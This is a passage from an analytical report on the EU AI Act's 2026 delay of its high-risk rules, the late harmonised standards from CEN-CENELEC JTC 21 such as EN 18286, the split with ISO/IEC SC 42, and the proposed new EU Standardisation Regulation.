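The final law left out the link to standards. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the law would then take the wording of Parliament's position. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as fixed dates in Article 113 and does not require confirmation from the Commission.

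The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Until then, companies could not be sure that the August date would move.

In recital 40, part of the law's explanatory preamble, Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing the late standards and the late creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. They also mention late common specifications and guidance, both of which were the Commission's responsibility, so the Commission was behind schedule as well as the standards bodies. JTC 21's missed deadline in August 2025 had made common specifications an option.

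The legislators do not say directly why they dropped the trigger, but legal certainty is the most likely reason. They tell the Commission to have support measures ready in good time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Under the proposal, a company's deadline would have depended on when the Commission judged the available support "adequate", and the company might have had only six months' notice. Fixed dates also put more pressure on JTC 21, because the rules will apply whether or not it finishes.

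A new paragraph in Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", to help manufacturers comply with the Act and existing product laws together. These should build on the Act's own harmonised standards, and much of the work therefore depends on texts JTC 21 has yet to deliver. The legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main regime but let manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until the machinery rules have their own.

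Besides postponing deadlines, the regulation adds a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not realistically comply without standards. Parliament and Council accepted a version of this argument, writing that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the August 2026 date risked significantly raising costs. A company that guesses what a regulator will accept may have to redo the work once the standard appears.

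ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation, rejected this reasoning before the Commission published its bill. It argued that standards are voluntary and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations". It said that the Act already sets out duties that companies can act on, and that companies in other regulated industries are used to standards that change over time. ANEC added that the risks to safety and fundamental rights exist today, and that postponement would signal that slow technical work can stall a law.

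ANEC, which takes part in JTC 21, attributed the delays not only to technical difficulty but also to poor management, a lack of understanding of how to draft such standards, and "obfuscation", though it gave no examples. Nothing suggests that companies slowed the drafting on purpose, but they did have the incentive that ANEC worried about. Many of the committee's experts work for companies that the rules will bind, and under the Commission's proposal slower drafting could have delayed those companies' obligations. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, although the late standards had already helped companies win a postponement.

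The strength of ANEC's legal argument depends on the kind of system. A provider of recruitment software may assess its own product whether or not a harmonised standard exists. For some other regulated products, the law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a standard, these manufacturers may have to pay for an outside assessment.

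On this reasoning, product manufacturers had the stronger claim to extra time. Yet Parliament and Council delayed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and only twelve for Annex I systems. Product manufacturers still have the later deadline, as they did in the original Act.

The delay leaves people such as job applicants with less protection. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but recruitment software does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, logging and human oversight until December 2027. The exemption in Article 111 could keep some products launched before that date outside the rules for years. A shorter delay for Annex III, or a narrower exemption for products launched during the delay, would have addressed much of the companies' complaint while better protecting the people affected.

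### Which standards have arrived

The working group for the quality management standard agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting. Public Enquiry opened on 30 October, according to the Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the two bodies had published the standard as EN 18286:2026, the first in support of the AI Act.

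The Commission then cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later. EN 18286 became the AI Act's first harmonised standard almost eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set.

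None of the other requested standards had reached publication when CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286 in July. ETUC had described their progress in December 2025:

| Subject | State in December 2025 | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Committee ballot starting | Public Enquiry from 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Committee ballot starting | Public Enquiry from 11 February 2026 |
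| Conformity assessment | Drafting restarted | Public Enquiry by February 2026 |
| Risk management | Group reviewing more than 400 requests for reconsideration | Complete draft by mid-December |
| Cybersecurity | Rewriting after the Commission's review | Comments resolved by end of January 2026 |
| Datasets | Drafting, with more contributions needed | Working draft by early 2026 |
| Bias | Drafting | Working draft by early 2026 |

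EN 18286 took nine months from the start of its Enquiry to the July announcement, and another two and a half months to reach the Official Journal. If the two trustworthiness standards entered Enquiry on schedule and moved at the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would publish them in October and November 2026, and the Commission would cite them in January 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have the final texts just over a year before the rules apply, close to the twelve months they say they need.

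The standards on datasets and bias, which a provider of recruitment software needs most, have much less time. To meet the fourth-quarter target at the pace of EN 18286, they would have had to enter Enquiry by the end of March 2026, only a few months after their first working drafts were due.

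## October 2025 to December 2026: the effect on alignment with ISO/IEC standards

The Commission had let CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO/IEC standards for the AI Act, provided they adapted the texts to EU law. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, wrote in its report on 2024 that JTC 21's standards were "in many cases" adoptions of international ones. By September 2025, however, JTC 21 was itself writing all five of the standards that its slides for the Council of the EU listed as "foundational", which covered trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. It was also writing its own standards on datasets, bias and computer vision.

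The move towards European texts therefore began before CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025 and before the Commission proposed any delay. The purposes for which ISO and IEC wrote their standards explain much of this move.

### Two standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives, decides how much risk it will accept, and works through a list of possible controls. It may leave out any control if it can justify doing so. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but the certificate does not establish whether a particular product is lawful.

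Article 17 of the AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems and leaves them less choice. They need written procedures for tasks such as controlling the design, testing the system before, during and after development, managing data, monitoring products already on sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. They also need a strategy for complying with the Act, including when they modify the system. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to turn these duties into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

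ETUC reported in December 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements and that EN 18286 was meant to cover them. A recruitment software company, for example, could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no procedure for reporting a serious incident within the Act's time limits, which exist only in EU law. It could build on its documented procedures and clear responsibilities, which both standards require, but it would have to add the parts that the Act makes compulsory.

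### Whose risks?

The gap is wider for risk management. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies ISO's general risk management approach to AI. Under that approach, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's standardisation request has the same focus. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, quotes the request's reference to risks that arise from "the design and development of AI systems".

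Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants slightly more often than younger ones with the same qualifications. A company using ISO/IEC 23894 would ask how this could affect its own aims, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Under the guidance, it would also consider the effects on individuals and society, but it would decide how much those effects count. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the harm to applicants is the main concern, even if it costs the company nothing. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

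ISO/IEC 23894 also contains only guidance, so a company can't prove that it meets a legal requirement by following it. If JTC 21 had changed each relevant "should" to "shall" and replaced the definition of risk, little of the original would have been left. JTC 21 is instead drafting its own standard, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft).

Europe can still adopt international texts for limited purposes. In 2024 CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in some common machine learning tasks. *Standardised bias?* points out that this is a technical specification, not a full standard. It can help engineers, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

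A shared text is still possible. Europeans could write the requirements that the Act needs and submit them to an international vote through parallel development, which was the plan for two of the standards until October 2025.

### ISO and IEC refuse parallel development

*EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 27 October 2025 that SC 42 had decided not to develop two "key standards" for the AI Act in parallel with CEN and CENELEC because the European bodies had suspended their usual consensus process. The United States and other countries also opposed CEN's leadership of the work. SC 42 had just held its plenary meeting in Sydney, which began four days after the European technical boards adopted their faster drafting procedure.

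Committee projects are confidential, and public accounts do not name the two standards or show how each country voted. The standards on datasets and bias are plausible candidates because both were European-led and among the drafts that the boards had fast-tracked. But this is an inference, and the computer vision standards were also European-led.

The refusal makes procedural sense. If CEN led the drafting, gave the work to a small group of European experts and then skipped the final vote, countries outside Europe would have less chance to correct a text published under ISO's and IEC's names. But the Europeans had not entirely abandoned consensus, since they kept the working groups' comments and the national vote at Public Enquiry.

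European leadership could also have reduced American influence, because it would have moved two important drafts away from a committee that Americans help to run. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee's first appointed chair was American, and ANSI, the American standards institute, supplied its manager.

Parallel work on the two standards does not appear to have resumed. JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, with observers from Japan and Canada, but ETUC's account of the meeting mentions no agreement with SC 42 to restart the work. In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the drafts on datasets and bias only under European numbers.

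### What continued

The refusal did not end cooperation between the two committees. Several projects led by ISO and IEC went ahead, and JTC 21 kept its part in them:

| Project | Subject | Lead | State in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | ISO/IEC | Ballot open until 10 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language systems | ISO/IEC | Consultation on committee draft until 12 December |
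| ISO/IEC 42102 | Describing AI methods and capabilities | ISO/IEC | Committee draft approved with comments |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | ISO/IEC | Joint ballots with JTC 21 planned |
| EN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | CEN and CENELEC | Consultation on working draft until 17 December |

The result is uneven, as the second and last rows show. ISO/IEC 23282 and EN 18281 have nearly the same purpose, to explain how to measure the quality of a system's results. But a company whose product reads both text and images may have to follow the international standard for the text and the European one for the images.

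Two standards will probably cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common logging capabilities and a model for the information to record. Portail Qualité listed it as still under development in July 2026, along with ISO/IEC 23282. By then JTC 21 had divided its trustworthiness standard again, giving logging its own European part, prEN 18229-1. JTC 21's calendar describes the ISO/IEC texts as "supporting" standards, which suggests that the European standard will state what the Act requires and companies can use the international one to work out the details. A developer in Canada could then build its logs to ISO/IEC 24970 and add whatever the European text requires. This would preserve much of the practical benefit of alignment without giving the international text legal force.

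CEN and CENELEC took a similar approach to management systems. From 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, while the Enquiry on EN 18286 was open, European national bodies voted on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Only EN 18286 would provide the presumption of conformity. The Luxembourg data sheet of July 2026 does not list a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but it names only five of JTC 21's 18 published documents, so the national bodies may still have approved the adoption.

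### The trade dispute

Peter Brown presented American industry's case in an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing that American stakeholders supported the pause in cooperation because they saw the EU putting regulatory sovereignty ahead of compatibility. Brown advises on standards at Venable, a US law firm, and the article includes an invitation for interested organisations to contact him there. His clients would gain from one standard for all markets.

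Brown argued that standards written only to implement a regulation create barriers around markets, and that they may conflict with WTO guidelines on technical barriers to trade if a small group writes them without open consensus. He also thought the Commission had overlooked existing international standards, partly because the European bodies receive money for developing new ones. He repeated the complaint that European countries vote in both the European and the international committees, while other countries have no vote on European standards that their exporters may need to follow.

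The complaint about votes is accurate, but American companies have influence in other ways. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) opens with one of them, Oracle, as an example of the technology industry's influence on European AI standard-setting. The United Kingdom may have a better grievance than the United States. It must adopt CEN and CENELEC standards because it is a member of both, as Brown notes, but since 2023 it has had no decisive vote on standards the Commission requests.

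WTO law gives the EU more room to depart from international standards than Brown implies. Members need not base a regulation on an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. Such objectives include health and safety, but the treaty's list is not exhaustive. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 23894 is inappropriate for protecting fundamental rights because it lets the company decide how much a harm to other people matters. That argument is weaker for logging, where countries' technical needs are similar.

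Defenders of the European approach told Brown that the standards had to match the Act's risk-based obligations. Companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to conform to the Act, so if the standard demanded less than the law, they could claim the presumption and still fall short of what Parliament and the member states had decided. Brown answers that global standards do not undermine the Act's conformity assessments. He is right that companies can use these standards as evidence, but that doesn't make them suitable for conferring the presumption.

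The European reply is convincing on what the standards must contain, but less so on how CEN and CENELEC produce them. The Act did not require the two bodies to shorten their procedure, and SC 42 gave their decision to do so as its reason for refusing.

### Free access to harmonised standards

Even where an international text fits the Act, copyright can prevent Europe from using it. ISO and IEC own the rights to their standards, and they and their national members earn money from selling copies. In March 2024, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the EU's Court of Justice overruled the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the copyright, but the Court held that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised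 standards because they form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

The ruling affects ISO and IEC because CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones. If the Commission cites such a standard, anyone in the EU can seek free access to it, even though the same text may be on sale outside the EU. ISO and IEC took the Commission to the EU's General Court in late 2024 to defend their rights. They now have a financial reason to keep their standards from becoming harmonised standards. JTC 21 also has a practical reason to write its own standards instead of adopting theirs.

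In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists the access dispute's effect on the use of international standards among the main problems of the current system. She writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and open standards. Common specifications would face the same problem if the Commission wanted to base them on ISO/IEC texts. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, warns in *Common Specifications* that the copyright question has to be resolved if these specifications are to be both accessible and internationally compatible.

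For the AI Act, this obstacle has probably mattered less than the content of the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 would not have been enough for Article 17 even if ISO and IEC had made it free. But the obstacle could become important for logging and language systems, where JTC 21 has chosen to rely on international work.

### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Its vice-president Stéphane Séjourné used the language of 2022, saying that Europe must "continue to set the rules", and gave both competitiveness and technological sovereignty as reasons for a strong standards system, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

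The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). That target is modest for AI, since EN 18286 became a harmonised standard less than three and a half years after the Commission first requested it. A four-year process starting from the same request would end in May 2027, about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, but companies say they need twelve months.

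Both of the Commission's requests for AI standards had deadlines, and CEN and CENELEC missed them, so clearer deadlines would not have prevented the delay. What happens after a missed deadline would matter more. The proposal presents common specifications as a "targeted fallback", which is close to their role under Article 41 of the AI Act. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open technology organisation, the proposal's procedure differs from the one in Omnibus IV, the Commission's 2025 package on product rules. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants a single procedure and strict limits because it fears that the system will otherwise fragment further.

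Other parts of the proposal could help alignment. The Commission would make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under conditions and safeguards. It could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes this because many important software standards come from bodies that the EU does not formally recognise, though the open source groups that ΕΕΛΛΑΚ supports would be among the main beneficiaries. If the final conditions allow it, the Commission could use an ISO/IEC specification without waiting for CEN and CENELEC to produce a European version. This would be a notable change, since the Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards.

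Companies could also rely on "interim deliverables" to support their claims of conformity until the full standard is finished. This would help providers facing a fixed legal deadline. But it could also lead companies to commit early to a European draft and make them reluctant to change if an international standard later took a different approach.

The Commission would write the Court's rulings on access into law and create repositories with free public access to standards developed under EU law. That would end the uncertainty for readers but would not compensate ISO and IEC for lost sales, so they might become even less willing to let Europe cite their texts.

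Small-business groups support the aims of the proposal but want changes. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), it and two other associations called for stronger representation. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, and JTC 21 aims to finish most of its current work first. The new rules are therefore more likely to shape the additional standards that the Commission must request under the amended Article 40.

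### More time or more haste?

The postponement of the high-risk rules could help alignment. Companies no longer need every standard at once, and Europeans have more time to take a draft to SC 42, answer objections from Japan or the United States, and vote on a common text. Brown thought the European and international standards could be reconciled once the EU had settled its rules on conformity assessment.

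There is little evidence so far that anyone has used the extra time to align more closely with ISO/IEC standards. CEN and CENELEC kept their target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and their faster procedure. ETUC expected from the start that the Digital Omnibus would not significantly affect JTC 21's work. Another round of international negotiation would also use up the extra time that the later dates were meant to give companies.

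The opposite reading, that haste is making the standards more European, fits the refusal of October 2025 well. CEN and CENELEC hurried because their standards were late, and SC 42 withdrew from two joint projects as a result. The Commission didn't propose the postponement until 19 November, so it can't have caused the withdrawal. Haste explains much less about quality and risk management, where JTC 21 had already chosen to write its own standards because the Act required something different. Common specifications would move the work further from ISO and IEC, at least if the Commission wrote them from scratch, but for AI they remain a fallback.

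Realignment is more likely in the second editions, which JTC 21 is due to begin as soon as it publishes the first. During that revision, companies will gain experience with the text, and the drafters will face less pressure from the legal deadline. CEN and CENELEC could offer the revision to SC 42 for parallel development with a full final vote, which would remove the stated reason for the refusal. They would still have to persuade countries outside Europe to accept requirements derived from EU law, and agree with ISO and IEC on who may read the result for free.
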